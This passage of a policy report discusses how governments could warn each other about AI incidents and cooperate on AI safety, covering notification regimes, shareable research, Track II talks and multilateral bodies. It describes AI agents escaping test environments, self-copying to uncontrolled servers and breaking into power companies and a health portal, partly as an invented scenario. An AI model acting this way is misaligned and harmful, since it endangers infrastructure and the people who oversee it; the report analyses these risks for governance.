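Sometimes the victim's government has to make first contact because the other government has detected nothing, and it needs a way to ask "Is this yours?" without making an accusation. Ruhl describes a harder case, in which China learns that an AI system in a third country is behaving strangely and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China and the United States could share information on a bilateral line, but the only government with authority over the developer would not be on it.

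### Reviewing it afterwards

After the emergency, both sides can compare what they knew and when. Under the bilateral proposal, a joint group of developers from both countries would do this. The developers would understand the technical evidence but would also be competitors examining each other's failures. Government engineers would be a safer choice, with companies answering their questions.

International aviation rules are a model because they require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. Investigators reviewing the Medicare case this way would have asked why OpenAI had no contact in Canberra to call and why nobody read the mailbox for five days, both of which are easy to fix.

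### Warnings about reactors, epidemics and hacks

Governments already warn each other about other cross-border dangers. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant. That September, countries adopted a convention on early notification through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It requires a country to give notice "forthwith" of an accident whose radiation could matter to another country's safety. The convention sets no deadline in hours and no numerical threshold, and it leaves each government to decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

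The World Health Organization's regulations, revised in 2005, are more precise. A government has 48 hours to assess an unusual outbreak and, if it is serious enough, another 24 hours to notify the organization. Governments must report even a single case of a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS. For other diseases, officials answer four questions, such as whether the outbreak is unexpected and whether it could spread abroad, and must notify the organization if at least two answers are yes. Gomez and colleagues borrowed the idea of automatic triggers for their AI criteria.

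These rules haven't prevented delays. The organization learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a statement on a local health authority's website. It asked the Chinese government about it on 1 January and got an answer on 3 January, although the rules allow 24 hours for a first reply. Governments have reason to hesitate to report. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, other countries banned flights from the region within days.

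Computer emergency response teams are the closest match for a system of AI incident warnings. The first began work in the United States in 1988, after a self-copying program spread across the early internet, and most countries now have one. The teams can exchange technical details, such as internet addresses used in attacks and samples of malicious code, without deciding who is to blame. They are used to daily contact, but politics can interrupt it. In 2022 their main international association suspended its Russian and Belarusian members.

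| System | Deadline | Can others find out anyway? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | "Forthwith" | Usually, from radiation monitors | Each government judges what is serious |
| Health | 48 hours to assess, then 24 to notify | Often, from doctors, travellers and the press | Honest countries may suffer travel and trade bans |
| Cyber response teams | None in general | Victims see the attack, but not who is behind it | Cooperation depends on trust |

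GCSP's article proposes that companies report AI incidents within 72 hours and says this matches practice in nuclear power and public health, but both are stricter once officials know that an event is serious. The health regulations also include a right to ask about a rumour and get an answer by a deadline, which none of the AI proposals described here spells out. Such a right would help most with incidents that a government has missed or would rather not mention.

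### An invented attack on three power companies

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased agent on a simulated electricity network. The agent gets onto the internet and treats three real power companies, in China, Canada and Brazil, as part of the exercise. It uses stolen login details to rent servers and keeps working from them. At hour 4, a Chinese city loses power.

In the right-hand column, the two governments have a channel, and the company also has a duty to call CAISI as soon as it sees a danger to people abroad.

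| Time | Without a channel | With a channel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | The company has seen an alert and stopped the test. It thinks the danger is over. No government knows anything. | The same. |
| 6 hours | The company has found the three power companies in its logs and is consulting lawyers. Beijing knows that an attack is coming from American-owned servers. The other governments know nothing. | The company called CAISI at hour 3. At hour 5 Washington sent Beijing the server addresses and described a suspected accident. Canada has them too, through its cyber response team. Brazil knows nothing. |
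| 24 hours | The company reports to California just before its deadline. Beijing suspects the American government and has put its forces on alert. Canada has found an intruder and doesn't know whose it is. | Chinese engineers have blocked the servers and restored the power. Beijing is asking whether there are other copies of the agent. Brazil has received the addresses from the response teams. |
| 48 hours | Washington explains the accident through its embassy. Beijing weighs this against two days of silence. Brazil reads about it in the news. | All three countries are checking for the same signs of intrusion. Beijing still has doubts about the explanation, but it has evidence to test it against. |

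The channel makes no difference in the first hour, and after that nearly all of its benefit depends on the company's call at hour 3. No American law in the table of reporting duties requires that call. If the company had waited the full 24 hours that California allows, the channel would have made no difference to Beijing during the first day.

The early message could also cause suspicion. If the company had missed a second set of servers, Washington's list would have been incomplete, and a new power cut at hour 10 would have looked like proof that the first message was a trick. The message should therefore include what the company has not yet checked.

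Brazil gets the warning late in both columns because the fast line connects only Washington and Beijing. Washington could send the server addresses to every national response team at the same time as it sends them to Beijing. It would lose some secrecy, but power companies in other countries could block the agent before it reached them.

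## What governments can share without helping a rival

Governments can easily share a list of servers that an AI agent is using to attack power companies, because the list helps the recipient block that attack and do little else. Most knowledge about AI safety is harder to share. A method that makes a model safer often makes it more useful too, and a test result can show a rival where a model is weak.

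Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual example of a safety technique that could also help a rival. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that earn high ratings. This makes the model easier to control and, for the same reason, a better product. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that the technique can instil Communist Party ideology as easily as American values.

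Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. Joint research may make everyone's AI more powerful. It may help the rival more than it helps the country that shares. It may expose secrets about something other than AI, such as a power grid. And it may give the rival an opportunity for sabotage.

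### The nuclear lock

The United States once gave its main enemy a safety technology called the permissive action link, a lock that keeps people from using a nuclear weapon without authorization. The Kennedy administration wanted these locks for the American weapons stationed with NATO allies in Europe because, according to the National Security Archive, it feared "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". In *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962), Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for all of these weapons.

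In the same period, the United States shared the basic design of its weapon locks with the Soviet Union, since an unauthorized Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too. It was able to withhold sensitive information about the weapons themselves because, as Bucknall and colleagues explain, the early locks were simple enough to describe separately. The Soviet Union gained better control of its weapons without learning how to make them more destructive.

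The United States did not do the same for Pakistan. RAND reports that American policymakers feared Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over them, which could have raised the overall risk. American experts also had not previously worked with their counterparts in Pakistan or China, which hindered sharing even when circumstances favoured it.

Both considerations apply to AI. Some safety knowledge is like the early lock, because a country can explain it without explaining how to build a powerful model. But even a safety method that reveals nothing about building one might encourage a rival to put AI in charge of weapons or power stations sooner. If the AI were safer than before but still unreliable, the danger could increase.

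### Safety research

Some safety research has already made AI more capable. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, and in a few cases their discoveries have inspired more efficient designs. Efficiency matters most to developers who are short of chips, including the Chinese companies that American export controls target.

Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, suggest three research areas that are less likely to help a rival build stronger systems:

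- keeping AI systems safe when they interact with each other
- stopping them from acquiring money or influence that their task doesn't require
- detecting when a system behaves abnormally.

Preventing harmful interactions between AI systems is especially suitable for joint work, because no country can do it alone when the systems belong to different countries. In the "flash crash" of 2010, fairly simple trading programs interacted badly and disrupted financial markets.

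RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most American methods on their own before long, but argues that even a few months' lead could be important, especially if progress speeds up. A technique that saved Chinese developers two months would cut the average American lead of seven months by more than a quarter.

Publication is the simplest way to share work that has little effect on capability. It gives the rival no special access and lets outsiders look for mistakes. *Strengthening global AI Safety* describes one shared agenda, the Singapore Consensus of 2025, in which over 100 experts from 11 countries set out research priorities. American and Chinese scientists publish together more than scientists from any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers. The main decision left for governments is whether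 companies should share their unpublished work.

### Evaluation methods

To find out how much harm a model could do, testers try to draw out its full ability, a process called elicitation. The same techniques can improve the model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly raised its performance on many tasks, and developers now build the instruction into some products. Developers can also use a good test of hacking skill as a target when improving a model.

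Guest and Williams therefore separate tests of offensive abilities, such as helping to build a biological weapon, from tests of evasive abilities, such as a model copying itself to a server its developer doesn't control. They would share methods for testing evasive abilities more readily, because a country has little use for a weapon that escapes its operators' control. The distinction is less clear in practice. In the Hugging Face break-in, the same hacking skills were used both to escape a test environment and to attack another company.

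*Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also proposes that the United States and China share some offensive tests, specifically the best ways of probing models for help with biological and chemical weapons. It cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for that help less reliably than American models did. Anyone can download Kimi, so Americans would benefit if its developer tested it better.

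A government could get much of the benefit of sharing a test method by sharing only part of it. Testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests requires only the requests, while testing whether it could really help also requires the correct answers. Governments can also share the software that runs the tests, such as Britain's Inspect, and agree on how much access an auditor should have, while keeping secret their techniques for eliciting a model's capabilities.

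### Test results on particular models

A test result reveals how strong an AI model is and where it fails. If a government learns that the AI in a rival's power stations is easy to confuse, it knows what to attack. Even the news that a company has started testing for a danger may suggest that its models are close to being dangerous in that way. Formal models of AI races differ on whether revealing capability makes a race safer, but the security objection to sharing results applies in either case.

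A country reveals less if it lets its rival check a specific claim instead of examining the model freely. For example, a developer can say whether it used one particular dataset without listing all its training data, which could expose trade secrets. Similarly, the Open Skies Treaty let member countries photograph military bases from the air, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls for scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to work out independent checks that don't expose a model's weights.

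Governments could begin with models that are already public, or with weaknesses the developer has fixed. Even that may be difficult. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models earlier in 2026. If two companies in the same country could not agree on this, rival governments are unlikely to start with unreleased models. Allied governments' testing institutes have run joint tests more easily.

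### Protection of model weights

The United States and China would each be safer if criminals could not steal the other's powerful models. But a detailed account of how a company guards its weights would help thieves, including those working for the government that receives the account.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest sharing standards while keeping each company's own defences secret. Countries already agree on international security requirements for encryption and build their own products to meet them. Researchers from both sides could also develop ways for an outsider to confirm that a company's model weights are adequately protected without seeing them. These measures don't help with models that anyone can download.

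### Threats from non-state groups

Neither government wants terrorists to get help from AI, and the two have cooperated on crime before, for instance by agreeing to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency. Even so, a joint study of how criminals might use AI to shut down a power grid would require sharing details of the grid's weaknesses. If a delegation talks mostly about AI-designed biological weapons, the other side may also conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the delegation's country has models that have become better at designing them.

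The experts can avoid most of this by working from published cases and invented scenarios. In an emergency, governments can also share technical traces of the particular attack.

Sharing tools that block misuse requires more care, because the two governments define misuse differently. China requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", so a filter that stops a model from explaining how to make a bomb might be adjusted to stop it from criticizing the government.

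### Where joint work is least risky

Working together differs from sharing a finished result because it can give a rival access to people and machines. Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas in which experts have proposed or begun cooperation.

| Area | Main risks | Ways to limit them |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | One side hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance; inspectors learn about a data centre's security | Develop the tools openly and pay outsiders to find flaws |
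| Protocols, such as safety frameworks and definitions of an incident | A country steers the standard to favour its own companies | Write down what all sides already know, and avoid sensitive subjects |
| Infrastructure, such as shared computing power | A partner uses it to build something harmful, or tampers with it | Share testing software that reveals nothing about national systems |
| Evaluations | Elicitation methods make the rival's models stronger; joint tests give it access to models | Keep to less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased answers |

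They judge the first two areas easier than the last two. Three months earlier, RAND had similarly recommended risk management and incident reporting as safer subjects than technical research.

This ranking covers only the risks of cooperation, and Bucknall and colleagues leave the benefits to later work. Protocols rank as low-risk partly because they contain little that is new. A common definition of an incident is still useful, since the September agreement lacks one. Verification is more useful, because a country can rely more on a rival's promise when it can check it. American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify nuclear agreements while their governments were still rivals.

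### Experts who can talk first

A government may want to know whether cooperation is possible before it commits itself. In Track II dialogues, experts meeting unofficially can try out definitions and proposals that officials could later adopt or ignore. These meetings can also help each side learn that the other takes a danger seriously.

The best-known series of meetings on AI safety is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which the computer scientists Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Yaqin and Stuart Russell started in October 2023. It has met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. The 2024 Beijing meeting proposed red lines that AI systems should not cross. The Venice statement that September, reprinted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, said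 developers should have to show their own country's authorities that their systems would not cross such lines. It also called for research on independent verification, according to the summary of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). The London declaration of 2026 concerns loss of control over AI.

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held a separate dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In 2026 Brookings published a report from these talks on a common understanding of the risks from non-state groups.

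Three American researchers spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026, shortly before President Trump's trip. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes how they divided the subject of loss of control. Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint, Elmgren explained methods of monitoring AI systems, and Kelly presented a method adapted from intelligence work for spotting early warning signs. They spoke at two public forums and met privately with officials, researchers and company representatives. A delegation from the US Congress was due to visit the same two cities.

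### What came of the talks

The best-documented result is in China. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to trace the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025. According to the paper, a small group of Chinese experts became concerned about AI safety in the late 2010s. Invitations to join international meetings and statements then made the subject more respectable in China, and the experts took the opportunity to create the association. Some of those occasions were official, including the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, so Track II was only partly responsible.

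The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue's influence on government talks is less certain. MacCarthy and Schonander write that it helped prepare the Geneva meeting of May 2024, but the only evidence they offer is that the dialogue came first. They also say Geneva focused on military AI, which doesn't fit well with the dispute there over technical risks and chip controls.

The spring visits came weeks before Trump and Xi agreed to hold an AI dialogue. But the three visitors themselves report that AI was already on the summit's agenda and that the US Treasury secretary was already following AI risks. The visits may have helped officials see what to discuss, but no public evidence shows that the governments would have acted differently without them. Neither of the September texts includes the scientists' red lines.

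The clearest example of Track II affecting a decision is the American general's reassuring call to his Chinese counterpart in 2020, which had nothing to do with AI. This kind of influence only becomes visible through later testimony and reporting, so outsiders may be underestimating what the AI dialogues have achieved, or greatly overestimating it.

Unofficial talks can continue when official ones stop. American and Chinese nuclear security experts met near Beijing in July 2026, although rivalry between their governments had ended official cooperation on the subject, according to NTI, an American non-profit that co-hosted the meeting.

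### Do the talks leak, and can the participants speak freely?

One objection to Track II talks is that they spread capability. A scientist might reveal a company's unpublished results to win the other side's trust, or let them slip while explaining a safety problem. Guest and Williams reply that participants can have valuable discussions without secret information, on topics such as how accidents might happen, how each country regulates AI, or what existing research implies. Keeping to such topics reduces the risk, but it can exclude the most worrying evidence, which often comes from unreleased models. Guest and Williams also don't consider that spies might target the people who attend.

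Information also flows in both directions. Former American officials argued in July 2026 that AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Their argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it gives Chinese participants a good reason to say less.

The other objection is that Chinese participants cannot speak freely, and that the meetings make their government look more concerned about safety than it is. Singer and colleagues partly support this. Chinese university presidents are generally party officials, and the government probably backed the new safety association mainly because it wanted to take part in international discussions. When they wrote in June 2025, the association showed few signs of testing Chinese models itself.

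But experts with no ties to the government would also be less likely to influence it. One of the association's leading members advises China's cabinet. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that self-improving AI systems could escape human control, according to the newsletter report *Special Edition*. A foreign listener can't tell how much of such a warning is personal conviction, but can learn what a well-connected expert is allowed to say in public.

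The American visitors were not neutral either. Kelly is a former White House official, Beall used to work at the Pentagon, and they went to make what they called "the American case". Participants on both sides may be sincere but unable to commit anyone to anything. What their governments do later, such as whether China starts testing its most capable models for loss of control, is better evidence of intent than the statements the experts sign.

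## Forums and networks that include more than two countries

A direct line connects only two governments, so ten countries need 45 lines for each to have one to every other. If they all connect to a shared centre instead, they need ten links. In general, *n* countries need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 direct lines or *n* links to a centre.

| Countries | Separate two-way lines | Links to a centre |
|---|---|---|
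| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 193 (all UN members) | 18,528 | 193 |

An eleventh country joining a group of ten would need ten new lines to reach each member directly, but only one link to a shared centre. The difference matters to a government with only a few people who understand AI. A centre can also send every country the same warning at once, and it can ask a government about a rumour without revealing who passed it on.

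But a centre can be slow. Forwarding messages automatically takes minutes, but if the staff must assess each message or ask the members what to do with it, a warning can take days. Secrets are also more likely to leak when more governments receive them. If each government that learns a secret has a 5% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 5% with one recipient and 37% with nine. Every member also has to trust the people who run the centre.

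Countries can use both a multilateral warning centre to share a list of hostile servers and a direct line to ask awkward questions. No multilateral body runs a warning centre for AI yet. Existing bodies mostly share test methods, scientific findings and statements of principle.

### The network of testing institutes

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union set up a network of their government AI institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), dropping the word "safety". They also changed its mandate to focus on the science of testing, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Britain coordinates the network, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

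The members ran joint tests in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the second, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third and largest tested AI agents, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* explains how the institutes divided the work. Britain led a strand on hacking, and Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. France and Kenya wrote new tasks, and six countries translated the material and checked the results in their own languages.

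In the first strand, even the best combinations of model and risk produced safe behaviour only 60–70% of the time, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise on ordinary conversation. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough. The lessons about method are more reliable:

- AI models that graded the agents disagreed with human checkers 23% to 28% of the time, and in most languages they were too lenient.
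- In the hacking strand, software faults in the test environment affected 13–40% of the tasks that the agents failed, so the scores may have understated the agents' ability.

A government that relied on such a score could underestimate a rival's model, so it helps to agree on methods before sharing results. The network (NAAIMES) completed its first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), around the time its members met in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guide covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and draw out a model's full ability.

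The network has published little about particular models. In its third exercise, it identified them only by letter, and the Canadian institute advises evaluators in a paper to withhold sensitive material such as test questions on biological weapons. American participation is uneven. The United States hosted the December 2025 meeting but is not listed as a participant in either of the 2025 tests. NIST, the agency that houses the American institute, says the institute will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST 2026).

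### Could the institutes handle emergencies?

Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) describes how governments reacted separately to an AI harm that crossed borders. In December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began producing thousands of sexualized images an hour of people who had not consented, including children. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, Britain opened an investigation, French investigators raided the Paris offices of the social network X, and California ordered xAI to stop. xAI then blocked the images only where they were illegal.

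The article proposes a standing network of institutes, including China's, that would have to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours. That would help with an agent that breaks into computers unnoticed, but it would have done little about Grok. Every government involved already knew what Grok was doing but lacked authority over a company in another country. The article also proposes agreements that would oblige each government to take action under its own laws, which address this problem more directly.

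The British think tank Chatham House would start with rapid-response teams from allied countries' institutes, because allies already trust each other and share intelligence. It sees the existing network as the most likely host for the teams. Allies could set this up sooner, but it would leave out China, where an American AI agent's victims might be and where most of the leading downloadable models come from.

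### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, by consensus in August 2025. But when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States demanded a vote and called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Ukraine abstained because it suspected the Russian nominee of a conflict of interest.

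The United Nations panel includes two American and two Chinese members, who serve in a personal capacity. It publishes a yearly report and shorter briefs on single subjects. Its preliminary report of July 2026 describes an "evidence dilemma", in which proof of a danger may arrive too late for governments to act on it. The report recommends no policies. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel's two chairs argued that recommendations would politicize its evidence.

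One of those chairs, Yoshua Bengio, also leads the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose advisory panel has members nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. Both reports give governments that cannot test frontier models a shared account of what those models can do. That could help create common knowledge of the dangers, but a yearly report is too slow to warn anyone of an incident.

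The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 60 ministers attended. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

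Before the meeting, the organizers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. This is understandable, since many governments have hospitals and schools that could use AI and no frontier developers to regulate.

The co-chairs published a summary in September, and UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists its four points of emerging agreement:

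1. AI holds great promise, which countries must weigh against its risks.
2. Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide who benefits.
3. AI must respect human rights and, above all, protect children.
4. Nobody can govern AI alone.

Loss of control, incident warnings and the pace of development are not on the list. In January, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had suggested six results for the first two sessions, beginning with a global framework for testing frontier AI. Governments have one session left to produce it, on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, because the Dialogue's mandate ends after that session. The new co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must also try to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, according to the Center's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second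 Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

### Summits, the G7 and two rival clubs

A separate series of summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Their focus moved from safety towards investment and development, and the list of signatories changed each time. The United States and China both signed at Bletchley. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. In New Delhi a year later, more than 80 countries signed a broader text, including the United States and China.

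None of these declarations is binding. The summits' most durable results are the bodies and projects that grew out of them, including the institute network and the safety report that Bengio leads.

The G7 has a narrower tool, a common questionnaire that companies answer voluntarily under its Hiroshima process. It covers how they find and reduce risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, took part in the first round in 2025. The OECD does not check the answers, so they are mainly useful for comparing what companies say they do. The G7 updated the framework in May 2026, but its leaders did not mention it in their texts from Évian in June.

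China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to develop AI together and plan to base it in Shanghai. A Chinese state research academy has also invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for testing models. If many join, there could be two groups of evaluators whose results are hard to compare.

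The United States leads Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. It grew to 24 signatories in June 2026, when Germany, the Netherlands, the EU and seven others joined. Its purpose is economic, but it includes many of the countries whose cooperation an agreement on AI hardware would need.

### Declarations on military AI

Governments have discussed military AI at summits on its responsible use, known as REAIM. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a modest call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the text from the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

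The United States also launched a declaration on military AI in 2023. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It commits the endorsing countries to principles such as testing military AI and training the people who use it. Each government judges its own compliance. These texts may help officers agree on what careful use means, but they give a government no evidence of what a rival's weapons do.

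### Who is missing

| Body | Who takes part | Who is missing | How often it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute network | Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States | China, India, the Gulf states, Taiwan | Meetings every few months |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from 37 countries | Experts from Taiwan and the Netherlands | Yearly report, with briefs in between |
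| UN Global Dialogue | 163 countries in 2026 | Taiwan, which is not a UN member, and about 30 countries that are | Yearly, with one session left |
| AI summits | More than 80 signatories in 2026 | Depends on the summit; the United States and Britain in 2025 | About once a year |
| G7 reporting framework | The G7 governments and companies that volunteer | The Chinese government; India and South Korea attended the 2026 summit only as guests | Reports that companies update |
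| World AI Cooperation Organization | China and other signatories, 29 in all | The United States | Founding agreement signed in July 2026 |
| Pax Silica | The United States and other signatories, 24 in all | China; Taiwan supports it through a separate statement | Two summits by June 2026 |
| REAIM declaration of 2026 | 35 countries | The United States and China | Summits in 2023, 2024 and 2026 |

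The United States and China take part together only in the UN Dialogue, some of the summits, and the scientific panel, whose members don't represent governments. The Dialogue and the summits are the largest meetings in the table, and they handle the least sensitive information. The technical work on testing happens in a network that doesn't include China. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but its political status keeps it out of the UN bodies.

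### Should the group be small or wide?

A small group of leading states can agree faster than a large group. Suppose each country has a 95% chance of accepting a draft, independently of the others, and all of them must accept it. Two countries will both accept it 90% of the time, and ten will all accept it 60% of the time. With 163 countries, the chance is about one in 4,000. Negotiators in a large group therefore remove anything that even a few governments dislike. Critics complained that this happened with the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, which led to the Dialogue.

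The pace of frontier AI also depends mostly on a few countries. By the UN panel's figures, the United States and China have 90% of the world's AI computing power, so adding every other country to an agreement between them would cover only another 10%.

The first reason to include more countries is that last 10%. Data centres are easier to build than chip factories, and a developer facing limits at home could rent computing power in a country that had not agreed to any. If the leading countries paused, followers such as South Korea, Japan and India would have time to catch up. And when anyone can download a model, someone in any country can use it to attack targets in another.

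Countries that had no part in writing a rule also have less reason to follow it. After the 2008 financial crisis, rich countries wrote most of the new banking rules, and poorer countries had little say even though the crisis had hurt them too.

The right size for a group depends on its purpose. A warning system should include as many countries as possible, because a warning is more useful when more governments receive it, and governments can pass one on without agreeing about anything else. A limit on frontier development becomes harder to negotiate with each new party, so the countries near the frontier could write it first and later invite hosts and followers to join, offering them a share in the benefits. The risk is that the founding countries never invite the others, or invite them only on terms they can't change.

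Turobov gives another reason not to wait for one universal agreement. International bodies often want the same result but use different methods, which he calls "functional equivalence". For example, four of them want people to be able to question decisions made with AI. The Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on officials who must authorize the use of AI, while the Southeast Asian group ASEAN requires that people know when AI has affected a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense in local cultures, and the G20 asks its members to follow common principles. Countries could recognize each other's methods instead of writing identical rules. If a dispute stalls one forum, work can continue in the others.

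He adds that focusing on the United States and China also hides how bodies without advanced AI gain influence by hosting talks and setting the agenda. The AI principles that the OECD published in 2019 were not binding, but by 2024 the G20 had endorsed them as a baseline.

This argument is persuasive for everyday uses of AI, where a country with good rules protects its own people whatever its neighbours do. It is less persuasive for the most dangerous systems. If nine countries have equivalent safeguards and a tenth has none, an agent that escapes in the tenth can still attack the other nine.

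### What middle powers could do together

Middle powers are countries with considerable wealth or expertise but far less AI capacity than the United States or China. They include Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, India, Canada and Australia. None can set the pace of frontier development, but together they have several ways to influence it.

The institutes can share the work of testing, as they did in the joint exercises. A new agreement between Britain and Australia provides for joint research and staff exchanges, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. Sharing work matters because the institutes' budgets are small. Britain gave its institute £100 million for its first two years, which is less than a leading developer spends in a week. Together, the institutes could test more models in more languages, and officials in Beijing or Washington might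 take their findings more seriously than a rival's.

Middle powers can also warn each other of incidents without waiting for either of the two leading powers. When an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026, for example, other middle powers could have checked their own health systems for the same agent.

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states have the most influence over AI developers through their supply of chipmaking equipment, memory chips and electricity. In theory, they could supply these only to developers that meet a safety standard, but they compete with each other for investment, and many depend on American protection. The United States has already organized some of them around its own aims through Pax Silica.

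Some countries could act as go-betweens. Singapore belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes and brought American and Chinese scientists together for the Singapore Consensus in 2025. It could pass test methods between the network and Chinese institutes more easily than Britain or the United States could.

The main obstacle is that middle powers depend on the companies that sell access to the best models, which makes them reluctant to impose strict rules on those companies. The EU has gone further than most, but it has postponed its AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months. Countries that buy American models can also lose access to them at short notice, as they did when export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two in June 2026. That risk gives middle powers a reason to cooperate, but also to stay on good terms with the United States.

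### Will wide agreement take a crisis?

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Chatham House, 2026) that it will probably take a disaster to get countries to cooperate on AI. The United States and China put national advantage first, middle powers want access, and international institutions cannot enforce anything. Better-designed summits will not change these interests. A disaster might, because it could make doing nothing worse for governments than cooperating, but the opportunity would soon pass as attention moved elsewhere. They therefore recommend that governments prepare now by drafting agreements they can adopt quickly, giving their AI institutes a formal role in emergencies, setting up private lines between officials, and rehearsing.

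The paper tests this on three crises and concludes that lasting rules are most likely when a crisis has a clear cause, harms all the major powers alike, and falls in a field with respected experts and working institutions.

| Crisis | What happened | Lasting international result |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Banks failed in many countries at once; assets lost more than $2 trillion in value | A stronger role for the G20, the Financial Stability Board, and the Basel III rules for banks |
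| WannaCry, 2017 | Malicious software locked over 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day | Minimal, though Britain reformed its own response to cyberattacks |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | More than 7 million recorded deaths, and perhaps 19–36 million in all | Little or none; parts of a later pandemic agreement do not bind anyone |

According to the paper, only one of the three produced strong international rules. That is weak evidence that a crisis will break the deadlock, though the paper does say that a crisis guarantees nothing.

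Basel III, the successful case, is also the least like AI. Its rules revised an agreement that bank supervisors had first reached in 1988 and had already updated once, while governments have no international agreement on frontier AI to revise. WannaCry is the closest match, since it was software that spread across borders within hours, but it changed little outside Britain. Wilkinson and colleagues credit it with clarifying that states should not attack hospitals and other essential services, though they also note that UN experts had begun to write such norms by 2015, two years before the attack.

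The COVID-19 pandemic weakens the case for the paper's advice about institutions. The World Health Organization was more than 70 years old and had detailed rules on reporting outbreaks, yet governments blamed each other and competed for vaccines. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that the organization was already weak and could not enforce its rules. Any AI body that governments are likely to create soon would also be weak and unable to enforce its rules.

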